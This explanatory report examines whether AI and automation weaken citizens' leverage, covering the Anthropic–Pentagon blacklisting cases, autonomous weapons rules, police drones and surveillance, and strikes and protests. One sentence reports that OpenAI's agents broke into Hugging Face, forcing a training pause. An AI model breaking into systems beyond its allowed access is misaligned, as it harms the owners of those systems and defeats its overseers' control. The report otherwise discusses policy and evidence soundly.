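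Two courts have since ruled differently, partly because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. In August the district court in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the narrower law. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation.

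On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain but can't stop its contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

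The courts also disagreed about how much control a supplier has. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits technically or see directly how the military used Claude. The appeals court replied, in effect, that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will always need new versions. Both points are correct, and they show how a supplier differs from a soldier. Kwak could refuse a particular order on the night he received it, but a supplier has to refuse months earlier, in a contract or in training, without knowing what the order will be.

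The majority's reading of the law could affect other safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." If a company trained a model to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends, without a Pentagon request, it might count as a supply chain risk under the same reasoning. Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that the law covers only deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

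Other suppliers did accept. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified networks, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its contract kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policy. After criticism, it added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April, according to press reports. Under the reported terms, the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations.

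Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI, and the Pentagon found replacements far more easily than Yoon could have replaced a special forces commander at midnight. The refusal may still have had an effect, because public attention to the dispute probably helped lead OpenAI to add a ban on surveillance. Anthropic also kept some leverage because its models are useful. The San Francisco court noted that the government was discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos, while still defending the designation in court. A supplier with a clearly better model is harder to replace, and it would be harder still to replace suppliers that all insisted on the same limits.

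The dispute is only weak evidence for the seizure account, because terms like these would be demanded both by a government that wanted AI that would never refuse it and by an ordinary defense ministry that disliked being told how it could use its own equipment. A judge also ruled against the president and the defense secretary, which is what we would expect from courts if the continuity account were right.

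### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may hunt for tanks on its own. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

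A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. That makes "all lawful uses" a weaker limit on autonomous weapons than it appears, since many of the restrictions on them are department policy rather than law. The Constitution and several statutes do restrict surveillance of Americans, although Anthropic and others think these laws leave large gaps.

International rules are further away. On November 21, 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on an agreement about autonomous weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Most countries had supported negotiating a binding protocol. By the last night, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases,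 and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Because the conference decides by consensus, either country can also block a binding agreement in 2028.

Even a strong agreement might do little to protect citizens from their own government. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and similar disturbances. Unless the new text goes further, a government could comply with it and still send autonomous weapons against a crowd. This limit also makes the talks a poor test of the seizure account, because major powers resist limits on weapons they hope to use against one another, whatever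 they intend at home.

### What would favor the seizure account by 2030

Falling troop numbers would be some evidence that machines are replacing soldiers if recruiting goals also fell and the armed forces took on as much work as before. Alone, they would fit the displacement account as well as the seizure account. The seizure account also requires that only a few people remain and that they answer to one person.

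The command structure would therefore be stronger evidence if, by 2030, one American headquarters directed most of the country's armed autonomous systems and controlled their software, Congress had never passed a law limiting that headquarters, and a few operators could run hundreds of machines. An ordinary military might end up with one of these arrangements because it was efficient, but would be much less likely to end up with all of them.

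Preparations to use machines at home would be a stronger sign than anything the military bought for a foreign war. Most drone swarms built to sink ships would be useless in a city square, but armed ground robots stationed near a capital, under a unit that reports directly to the head of state, would have few purposes other than use against citizens. Police automation matters for the same reason.

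South Korea could be a good test. Its birth rate is so low that its army will have to shrink, so it has strong reasons to buy machines whether or not any future president wants to seize power. If it automates the units that guard the capital, but several officers must still approve their use and the assembly can stop them, that would support the continuity account. If the president alone could command those units, a future president who declared martial law, as Yoon did, would no longer need to persuade a commander like Kwak to carry out his orders.

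## Automation in policing and crowd control

A government that wants to clear a square or end a blockade usually sends police before soldiers. American law generally keeps federal troops out of ordinary law enforcement, and most democracies treat using the army at home as an emergency measure. Citizens' leverage therefore depends more on the police than on the army, because police officers have to be willing to push the crowd back. If machines took over this work, protesters would lose the chance to win those officers over, even if the army did not automate.

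Police use some machines to watch people and others to help each officer do more. A few machines apply force, and these would threaten citizens' leverage most if nobody had to decide when they fired. Machine surveillance is already common and spreading fast, but there is no well-documented case of police using a machine that applied force to a crowd without a person deciding when.

### Drones over American cities

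In December 2026 Phoenix began sending drones ahead of its police officers and firefighters. The drones stream live video to crews on their way to an emergency (O'Kelley, 2026, *Phoenix police and fire departments launch drone-first-responder program*). Such programs often keep drones on the roofs of public buildings, ready to launch as soon as someone calls 911.

Flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, which slowed these programs until the agency simplified the process in April 2025. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had obtained waivers under the new process, according to the digital rights group EFF, compared with 976 waivers in the previous seven years. Some agencies with waivers haven't started flying. CJTTEC, a research center funded by the Justice Department, found only several dozen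 working programs among an estimated 1,700 agencies that used drones in some way, and said the exact number was unknown.

Police also fly these drones over protests. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) used public flight records to show that Los Angeles police launched drones 31 times over a January protest against immigration raids and 32 times over an anti-Trump rally in March. Drones reached the March rally at 2 p.m., three and a half hours before police ordered the crowd to leave. A police lieutenant said officers were looking for specific people and recorded only crimes, but sometimes just wanted to see how big a crowd was. In New York, an officer told the trade site DroneXL that police had made more than 20,000 drone flights in 2025 by mid-October (*No Kings, No Parachutes, No Problem?!*), or about 70 a day.

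As with armies, the number of drones per operator is more informative than the number of drones. The head of Skydio, which supplies the Los Angeles police, gave a demonstration in which two officers flew eight drones between them while the software followed people automatically.

Elected councils can still stop these programs. A plan to expand police drones in Minneapolis failed in July when the council split evenly (*Minneapolis Police Drone Expansion Fails in Deadlocked Council Vote*, 2026), and neighboring St. Paul halted its own expansion in September (*St. Paul Leaders Halt Expansion of Police Drone Program*, 2026). These decisions are small, but they are what the continuity account predicts.

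### More technology and more officers

American immigration authorities have bought much more powerful tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents carry a phone app that checks photographs of faces against government databases. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that federal agents had used it more than 100,000 times. In 2025, ICE also gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system that helps officials decide whom to deport and track each case.

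None of this has reduced the number of officers. The Department of Homeland Security said in January 2026 that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in about a year. The technology lets each of them find more people, but the government still needs thousands of people willing to make the arrests. Hiring 12,000 more would be an odd way to depend on fewer enforcers, so the government more likely wanted many more arrests and used every means it had.

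In China the stated aim is closer to replacing people. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes a country with 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people, where police increasingly work from command centers. Software can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie and suggest where to send patrols and how many officers to send. The cities of Yichang and Wuyishan are introducing a system that can carry out some decisions itself, while people set its goals and approve the most important steps. Weber thinks the Communist Party wants a surveillance state that needs very few people to run it.

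China's surveillance system is still far from fully automated. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that it depends more on millions of informers and spies than on cameras or AI. A camera can show that a dissident visited an internet café, but a police officer still has to knock on the dissident's door. Weber accepts that robots can't do this yet, but expects that they soon will.

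### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether AI helps an autocratic government prevent unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats, drawn from news reports of 2014 to 2020, with 28,023 contracts between Chinese security agencies and face-recognition companies. This let them follow each prefecture, usually a city and its surrounding area, quarter by quarter.

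Police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. A year after buying the technology, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

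It was harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy this technology where people protest most, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local weather affects whether others join in, and police purchases can't affect the weather. The question was whether weather that usually brings more unrest had a smaller effect where police already owned more face recognition. Their main estimate is roughly:

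effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

The measure of police AI is the amount local police already had, in standard deviations above the average. The weather's effect on unrest was 0.92 in a prefecture with average police AI and 0.69 in one a standard deviation above average, so the extra technology removed about a quarter of the unrest that the weather would otherwise have caused. Buying cameras as well removed at least half. Cameras without face recognition had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies. The result for civilian AI makes it less likely that better local government explains the reduction in unrest.

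It is still an early result. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so places that bought a lot of face recognition may have differed in ways that Beraja and colleagues didn't measure. The estimate of 0.23 also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although it meets it once they allow for differences in population. The finding that police buy more after unrest is much firmer.

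Later research mostly points the same way. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used 8.2 million street-view images to map surveillance cameras in Chinese cities and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more capacity for face recognition had fewer protests, which the paper attributes to police identifying organizers and stopping them before a protest grows. Cities with more cameras did not have fewer protests. Cameras discouraged protest only within about 200 meters, and some of the protests they discouraged may have moved a block or two away.

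National counts of protests are harder to interpret, because a government can lower them by deleting posts about protests without preventing any. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China kept rising while surveillance expanded. They think surveillance makes protests harder to organize but doesn't remove the reasons for them, such as unpaid wages and seized land. But the latest count, in Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), was 846 protests in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of the fall. It estimates that a new government censorship campaign, begun in February, halved the number of posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

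It is also unclear whether other governments could get the same results by buying Chinese equipment. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that the equipment alone won't give them China's capacity, because they lack the party organization behind it. Carrozza and colleagues agree that the organization matters, but worry more about countries that never had it, since a ready-made system gives them a shortcut to that capacity. The answer depends on how well software can replace the neighborhood officials and informers who act on what the cameras record.

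### Watching the enforcers

A ruler can also depend less on enforcers' goodwill by making quiet disobedience harder. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each watch a small area, visit households and settle disputes. The work is tedious and sometimes risky, so many used to skip patrols or invent reports. In *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026), the sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 government contracts and found that protests fell in cities that began to monitor these workers digitally. The workers' phones now report their location, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol.

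Some neighborhoods also give the people who do this work a monthly score out of ten. According to interviews published by the Social Science Research Council, they lose one point for missing regular visits and two to five for failing to settle a complaint before residents organize around it.

Monitoring police and soldiers could weaken citizens' leverage even if none of these enforcers are replaced by machines. Enforcers who sympathize with a crowd rarely say so. They arrive late or pretend to misunderstand an instruction, as many South Korean soldiers did in 2024, and a commander watching a live map of their positions could see this immediately. They could still refuse openly, but that takes much more courage. Police in democracies also wear body cameras and carry tracking devices, often because citizens demanded them, so monitoring alone wouldn't show that citizens are losing leverage.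 One clearer sign would be a government punishing officers for being slow to move against a peaceful crowd.

### Machines that use force

Tear gas dropped from drones is the clearest case of machines applying force to crowds. Israeli forces first used it widely in 2018, against protesters at the Gaza border. According to the human rights project Lethal in Disguise, Israeli police first used it on Israeli citizens less than four years later, in January 2022, at a Bedouin protest in the Negev desert, and that spring they used it on Palestinians at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem.

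Police in the Indian state of Haryana have adopted drones that carry tear gas and spray indelible ink to mark people for later arrest. The Tribune's *Smart policing in Haryana, cops adopt drones to control crowd* notes that large protests used to require many officers, so needing fewer of them seems to be part of the appeal.

On November 28, 2026, police in Tirana, Albania, appear to have dropped tear gas from drones on an antigovernment protest. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported 61 people hurt and judged from videos that police had probably used drones, though officials had not confirmed it (UNN's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом*, 2026). The Albanian newspaper Gazeta Shqip published a photograph of equipment marked "Specrys" from a crashed drone (Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?*).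 An Israeli company of that name makes the system that Israeli forces use to fire tear gas from drones. International law does little to restrict such sales, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a weapon of war but allows police to use it domestically.

In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank, in Hebron and at the al-Aroub refugee camp. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track a target, and a soldier decides whether to fire.

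Police robots on the ground have done much less. Hangzhou's police introduced a humanoid robot in 2025, but Weber reports that Chinese robots may only identify suspicious behavior and guide people, so they can't arrest anyone. New York tried an unarmed robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it after a few months. Officers had to accompany it, so it didn't save much labor.

The United States has few laws on armed robots, and they vary from place to place. In 2016 Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. In 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill with remotely controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after a public outcry. A 2015 North Dakota law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not tear gas or Tasers. California requires police to get their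 local council's approval before they buy drones and other military-style equipment.

In all of these cases where the decision process has been reported, a person still decided to use force. Operators can still refuse, but protesters can't reach them to ask, just as people targeted by military drones can't reach the operators.

### Iran did it with people

In January 2026 Iran's rulers crushed a national uprising without needing to replace their security forces with machines. The protests began in late December, when Tehran shopkeepers closed their stores over the currency's collapse, and spread across the country. On January 8 and 9, security forces fired on crowds in many cities while the government cut off the internet. The government later put the death toll at 3,117, and human rights groups counted thousands more. The Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia and the police mostly obeyed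 orders.

Governments have massacred protesters for as long as there have been protests, and a ruler with enough loyal gunmen doesn't need robots to do it. This is a strong objection to treating automation as the main danger. If a government that can already massacre protesters automates its policing, that would be weak evidence that its citizens are losing leverage, because they had little to begin with.

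But loyalty on that scale takes years and large rewards to build. Iran's rulers spent more than four decades choosing recruits for their beliefs and rewarding them, and the Revolutionary Guards used their importance to gain control of a large part of the economy. Few elected leaders have such a force or could build one in a single term.

Automation would reduce the number of loyal people a ruler needs. Suppose 3% of a police force of 10,000 would fire on a peaceful crowd. If clearing the capital's main square takes 1,000 officers, the ruler has only 300 who will do it, and the attempt will probably fail. If machines reduce the number needed to 200, the ruler can succeed without persuading any more officers. The ruler would still have to identify the willing officers, and digital monitoring could help.

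Each of those 200 people would also matter more. If 20 refused, the force would shrink by a tenth, and a technician could stop the whole force by disabling the control system. But 200 people are far easier to select, pay and watch than 1,000. The danger is therefore greatest in places where most police would refuse to attack peaceful citizens, including most established democracies.

### What to count by 2030

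The most useful number would be how many people, including drone pilots, analysts and mechanics, the police need to control a crowd of a given size. No major police force publishes it. Researchers could estimate it from staffing records and flight logs for events that happen every year, such as May Day marches. Suppose a city used 40 people for every thousand marchers in 2026 and 10 in 2030. If the crowds were equally large and angry, and the police broke them up as easily as before, machines would have made the police much less dependent on their own members. If the number fell because the police were leaving peaceful marches alone, that would be good news.

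Changes in the law would be easier to see. Permission to drop tear gas by remote control is worrying, but a law that let a machine use force without a person's approval each time would be a much stronger sign, because a person still has to trigger the tear gas. A Chinese decision to let robots make arrests would also be a much stronger sign. Police can also act before a law authorizes them to, as they may have done in Tirana.

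The United States has about 18,000 separate law enforcement agencies, and no one person commands all their machines. Most of the agencies answer to local or state governments, so a president can't order the Phoenix police to send their drones against a protest. A president can give orders to federal agencies such as ICE, which makes ICE's purchases more important for the seizure account than anything a city buys. Local control would also mean less if hundreds of departments ran their drones through one company's software and the federal government gained the power to direct it. Washington might then be able to use a city's drones even if the city's police chief refused.

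## Do strikes and protests still win?

Strikes and protests can still win a great deal. Since 2024, American dockworkers have won limits on automation, Korean chip workers have won bonuses worth several years' pay, and crowds in Nepal have brought down a government in two days. But movements that try to overthrow governments have failed more often since about 2010, and this trend began too early for modern AI to have caused it.

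### What a strike costs an employer

A strike works by stopping output that the employer would otherwise sell. Suppose a call center earns $100,000 a day and its 500 workers walk out. The company loses $200 in revenue a day per striker. If an AI system can answer 80% of the calls, that loss falls to $40.

Automation can also give the remaining workers more leverage. Suppose a port terminal earns $1 million a day with 500 crane drivers, and remote controls then let 100 drivers do the same work. The terminal still stops if they all walk out, so the lost earnings per striker rise from $2,000 a day to $10,000. The drivers keep this leverage only until the employer finds a way to run the cranes without them.

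### More strikes, but fewer against private companies

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) counts 30 American stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers, compared with a 20-year average of 17.8 and a record of 470 in 1952. The count includes lockouts, in which the employer stops the work, but these are rare. The table takes the split between private and government employers from the Bureau's *More work stoppages in state and local government than private industry* (2026) and the numbers of workers from the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025*.

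| Year | Private employers | State and local government | Workers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 | 14 | 425,500 |
| 2020 | 2 | 6 | 27,000 |
| 2021 | 15 | 1 | 80,700 |
| 2022 | 14 | 9 | 120,600 |
| 2023 | 25 | 8 | 458,900 |
| 2024 | 21 | 10 | 271,500 |
| 2025 | 13 | 17 | 306,800 |

Major strikes against private companies have fallen by almost half since 2023, while those against governments have doubled. Unlike a company, a state government doesn't lose sales when its employees walk out, so the strikers rely on the public to pressure officials. Government workers stayed out for about three days each in 2025, compared with almost eleven for private workers.

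Smaller strikes show a similar shift. Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (2026) reports a university count in which the total number of American work stoppages fell by nearly 16% in 2025, while the number in health care and social assistance rose by 58%. AI can't yet do most of a nurse's work, so this roughly fits the displacement account. But the evidence is weak, because strikes bunch together when large contracts expire, as several did in 2023, and the office workers most exposed to AI seldom belonged to unions, so they held few strikes to begin with.

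### The dockworkers' contract

In October 2024, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days, which raised shipping prices and left cargo waiting at about three dozen ports. They won a 62% raise over six years, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). The dispute over automation lasted months longer. Fortune (2024) reported that the union's president, Harold Daggett, had demanded "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation."

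The union got less than that. Its *Master Contract* with USMX, the port employers' group, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading ships. Terminals may use them to stack containers in the yard, but must have at least one operator per crane when serving ships and trucks at the same time.

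For other new technology, an employer has to negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can delay a machine and bargain over who works with it, but it can't always keep the machine out. If an audit finds that a terminal has broken the rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day. If the terminal refuses to admit the violation, the union may stop work.

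Dockworkers won these strong terms because shutting down a port is expensive and a port is hard to replace. Donald Trump also helped by publicly taking their side on automation shortly before he returned to office.

The contract expires on September 30, 2030, so the next negotiation will be a useful test. If the union keeps the rule of one operator per crane without giving up much pay, it will have kept its leverage through six years of improving machines. A loss would be harder to interpret, because ports elsewhere had automated cranes decades before language models, and shippers can send some cargo through the West Coast, where the dockworkers' union accepted automation long ago.

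### Hollywood in 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. AI threatened their work more directly than the dockworkers', and both groups won rules on how studios could use it. Studios can't credit an AI system as a writer or force a writer to use one, and they must tell writers when material they give them came from AI. Employers need an actor's consent to use a digital replica of them, and in most cases must pay the actor again, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024).

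The actors' union won less protection against synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that don't copy any particular actor. The 2023 contract gave the union only a right to bargain over their use, according to its bulletin *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica*.

Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. The writers settled within weeks (Fortune, 2026) and got very little new on AI. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* says studios must notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment but has no right to any. Most minimum rates rose by 1.5% in the first year, less than inflation. The union put most of its effort into rescuing its health fund, which was short of money partly because there were fewer writing jobs.

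Actors did better. Under their new contract, a studio that wants a synthetic performer must show that it adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one, though the contract doesn't define that phrase. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so replacing an actor could cost a studio more than hiring one.

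It is hard to say whether the quiet renewals show union strength or weakness. Studios may have conceded early because they remembered the 2023 strikes, or the unions may have known their members couldn't afford another strike while work was scarce. The actors' vote doesn't settle the question, because support rose from 78% in 2023 to 91% in 2026 but turnout fell from 38% to 19%. The shortage of work began when studios cut production, so AI probably isn't the main reason the writers got so little.

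### Chip workers and the AI boom

The AI boom gave Samsung's chip workers more leverage because customers had few other places to buy memory chips. In September 2025, workers at Samsung's rival SK hynix won a bonus pool equal to 10% of operating profit, with no cap on individual payments. SamMobile (2026) reported that Samsung's union then demanded 15% of the chip division's profit and an end to Samsung's cap on individual bonuses, which was half a year's salary.

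When Samsung refused, the union planned an 18-day strike. The two sides signed a deal 90 minutes before the strike was due to start (The Asia Business Daily, *Dramatic Agreement Reached 90 Minutes Before Strike*, 2026). Samsung agreed to a special bonus pool of 10.5% of the division's earnings, with no cap, for at least ten years. It will pay the bonus in shares, and only if the division meets profit targets (Human Resources Online, *Samsung Electronics union calls off planned 18-day strike*, 2026). About 78,000 employees could each receive roughly $370,000 in the first year (Sobhan, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, 2026).

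A cabinet minister took part in the talks, which is very unusual in a dispute at one company, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The government expected so much tax revenue from chips that it could not easily let production stop. In this case, dependence on a few AI-linked companies made the government more attentive to some workers.

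Those workers are a small group, though. Employees in Samsung's other divisions complained that the deal favored the chip division, and a smaller union asked a court to block it. Workers who make phones or refrigerators can't delay the AI boom by striking, so they had much less to bargain with. Early displacement could look like this, with a few workers winning more than ever while most lose bargaining power. But such gaps between booming and ordinary industries existed long before AI.

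### The AI employees' letter

AI researchers ought to have as much leverage as chip workers, since their employers compete fiercely to hire them. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. By early August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324.

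The employees didn't threaten to stop work or ask any company to slow down at that point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It was therefore closer to a joint appeal by an industry than to a demand by workers on their bosses.

In September, the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Two days later, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026). The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but no new laws had passed by December. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model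 by six weeks.

The letter was addressed to the government, but the companies have so far done more. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the companies' actions. A week before it came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

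In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired. He was back within five days. The employees' position was unusually strong because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman back. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against loosening limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, but Google later accepted the Pentagon's terms.

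AI researchers will probably lose their leverage once models do most of the research, so a strike to slow AI down would be more likely to work before then.

### Why protest movements fail more often

The best-known data on protest comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studies campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. The data covers only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its full goal within about a year of its peak and clearly helped to bring that about. A movement that wins a new law or a minister's resignation, but not its main goal, counts as a failure.

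In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that slightly more than half of the 324 nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2019 succeeded. The success rate reached 65% in the 1990s, then fell below 34% after 2010. Only 8% of armed campaigns succeeded after 2010, which suggests that governments had become harder to overthrow by any method.

Chenoweth offers several explanations. Campaigns shrank from an average of 2.7% of the population at their peak in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. They also relied more on marches, which governments can often wait out, and less on strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. Social media helped people gather quickly but did less to help them plan or negotiate, and it made them easier to watch. More movements had a violent fringe, which can frighten off supporters and give a government an excuse for repression. Governments also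 learned from one another how to divide a movement without uniting the public behind it.

Of these explanations, only surveillance clearly involves AI. But the success rate was already falling in the early 2010s, before face recognition was widely used and about a decade before ChatGPT. A low success rate in 2030 would therefore continue an old trend and do little to distinguish the continuity account from the others.

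Chenoweth's figures in that article end in 2019. Newer counts mostly record the number of protests, which has risen in some countries. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth helps run, counted more than twice as many American street protests in the first two months of Trump's second term as in the same weeks of 2017. Protesters have brought down several governments since 2019, including Sri Lanka's in 2022 and Bangladesh's in 2024. These successes are mild evidence that AI has not yet made uprisings hopeless, although none of these governments had automated much of its policing.

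### Nepal, Minneapolis and "No Kings"

In September 2025, young Nepalis protested against corruption and a ban on most major social media sites. Police killed 19 people on the first day. On the second, crowds set fire to parliament, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took over security and helped negotiate an interim government, led by a former chief justice, that held elections in March 2026. The protesters won quickly, but their victory doesn't fit well in data on nonviolent campaigns, because the arson probably helped bring down the government. It also depended on the army's reluctance to save Oli, much as soldiers decided the outcome in Madagascar a month later.

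Protesters in Minneapolis won a smaller victory. The federal government sent about 3,000 immigration agents to the area in the winter of 2025–26, and in January agents shot dead two residents, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. People followed and filmed the agents, tens of thousands marched in bitter cold, and on January 23 hundreds of businesses closed for a day. On February 12, the administration announced that it was ending the operation. Officials said it had achieved its aims and that local authorities were cooperating more. That may be partly true, but the killings had also become a political problem for the president, and the protests and videos made that problem much bigger. Immigration agents kept making arrests elsewhere, so the protesters mostly shifted the government's use of force to other places rather than ending it.

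The "No Kings" marches against Trump were far larger but have produced fewer clear gains. Organizers counted nearly 7 million people in October 2025, about 2% of the population. That is a larger share than the average campaign drew in the 2010s, but the marchers had no single demand that the president could grant. They also marched on a Saturday, so few of them had to miss work and most businesses lost nothing. The marches may have helped recruit volunteers and voters, which would not count as success under Chenoweth's definition.

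Machines did not determine the outcome of any of these cases. Police drones can make a crowd easier to watch and clear, but in Nepal and Minneapolis the government gave way when repression became too politically damaging. If machines made repression less damaging, by sparing officers a confrontation or avoiding deaths on camera, later protests of the same size might win less.

### Why success rates can mislead

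People are more likely to strike when they expect to win, so the success rate of strikes is a poor measure of workers' leverage. Suppose each of 100 unions strikes only if its chance of winning is above 50%. At first, 40 of them have a 70% chance and the rest have a 30% chance. The 40 strike and 28 win. AI then weakens most of the unions, and only ten still have a 70% chance, while the rest have a 20% chance. The ten strike and seven win. The success rate is still 70%, although most of the unions have lost leverage.

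The number of strikes falls in this example, but it also falls when workers are so strong that employers give in early, so a fall alone doesn't show that workers have lost leverage. Samsung's union won one of the largest bonus deals in history without going on strike, so the deal would not appear in a count of strikes. The economist John Hicks pointed out in 1932 that if both sides could foresee how a strike would end, they would settle on those terms at once and save the expense. Many strikes therefore happen because one side has misjudged the other. AI could cause more of them simply by making it harder to guess how well an employer can manage without its staff.

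Protest has the same problem, but some people also march when they have almost no chance of winning, because they can't bear the situation any longer. A government that frightens away everyone else will face only these desperate protests. A success rate can also rise just because people have started asking for less, since stopping one data center is much easier than removing a president.

### Better measures

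For strikes, a direct measure of leverage is:

loss per striker per day = (normal daily output − daily output during the strike) ÷ number of strikers

Researchers could calculate this from the number of containers moved through a port, calls answered or episodes filmed. If a strike in 2030 reduced output by much less than a similar one in 2024, that would show that the employer had found a substitute for its workers. Researchers would also need to report the total loss and the number of workers, because the loss per striker can rise after most of the jobs have gone, as it does for the crane drivers.

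Concessions are worth tracking too, including those employers make without a strike. The best comparison is between workers who bargain with the same employers but differ in how easily AI can do their jobs. Hollywood studios, for example, bargain with writers and with the electricians and camera crews who work on set. If writers' contracts got steadily worse while the crews' contracts did not, AI would be a likely cause. If both got worse, the more likely cause would be studios making fewer films and shows, although AI-generated video could eventually replace work on set as well.

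Researchers could study protests by recording what people demanded, how much work or business they stopped, and what the government conceded, including any concessions it made before anyone marched. They could also compare cities that have automated much of their policing with similar cities that have not.

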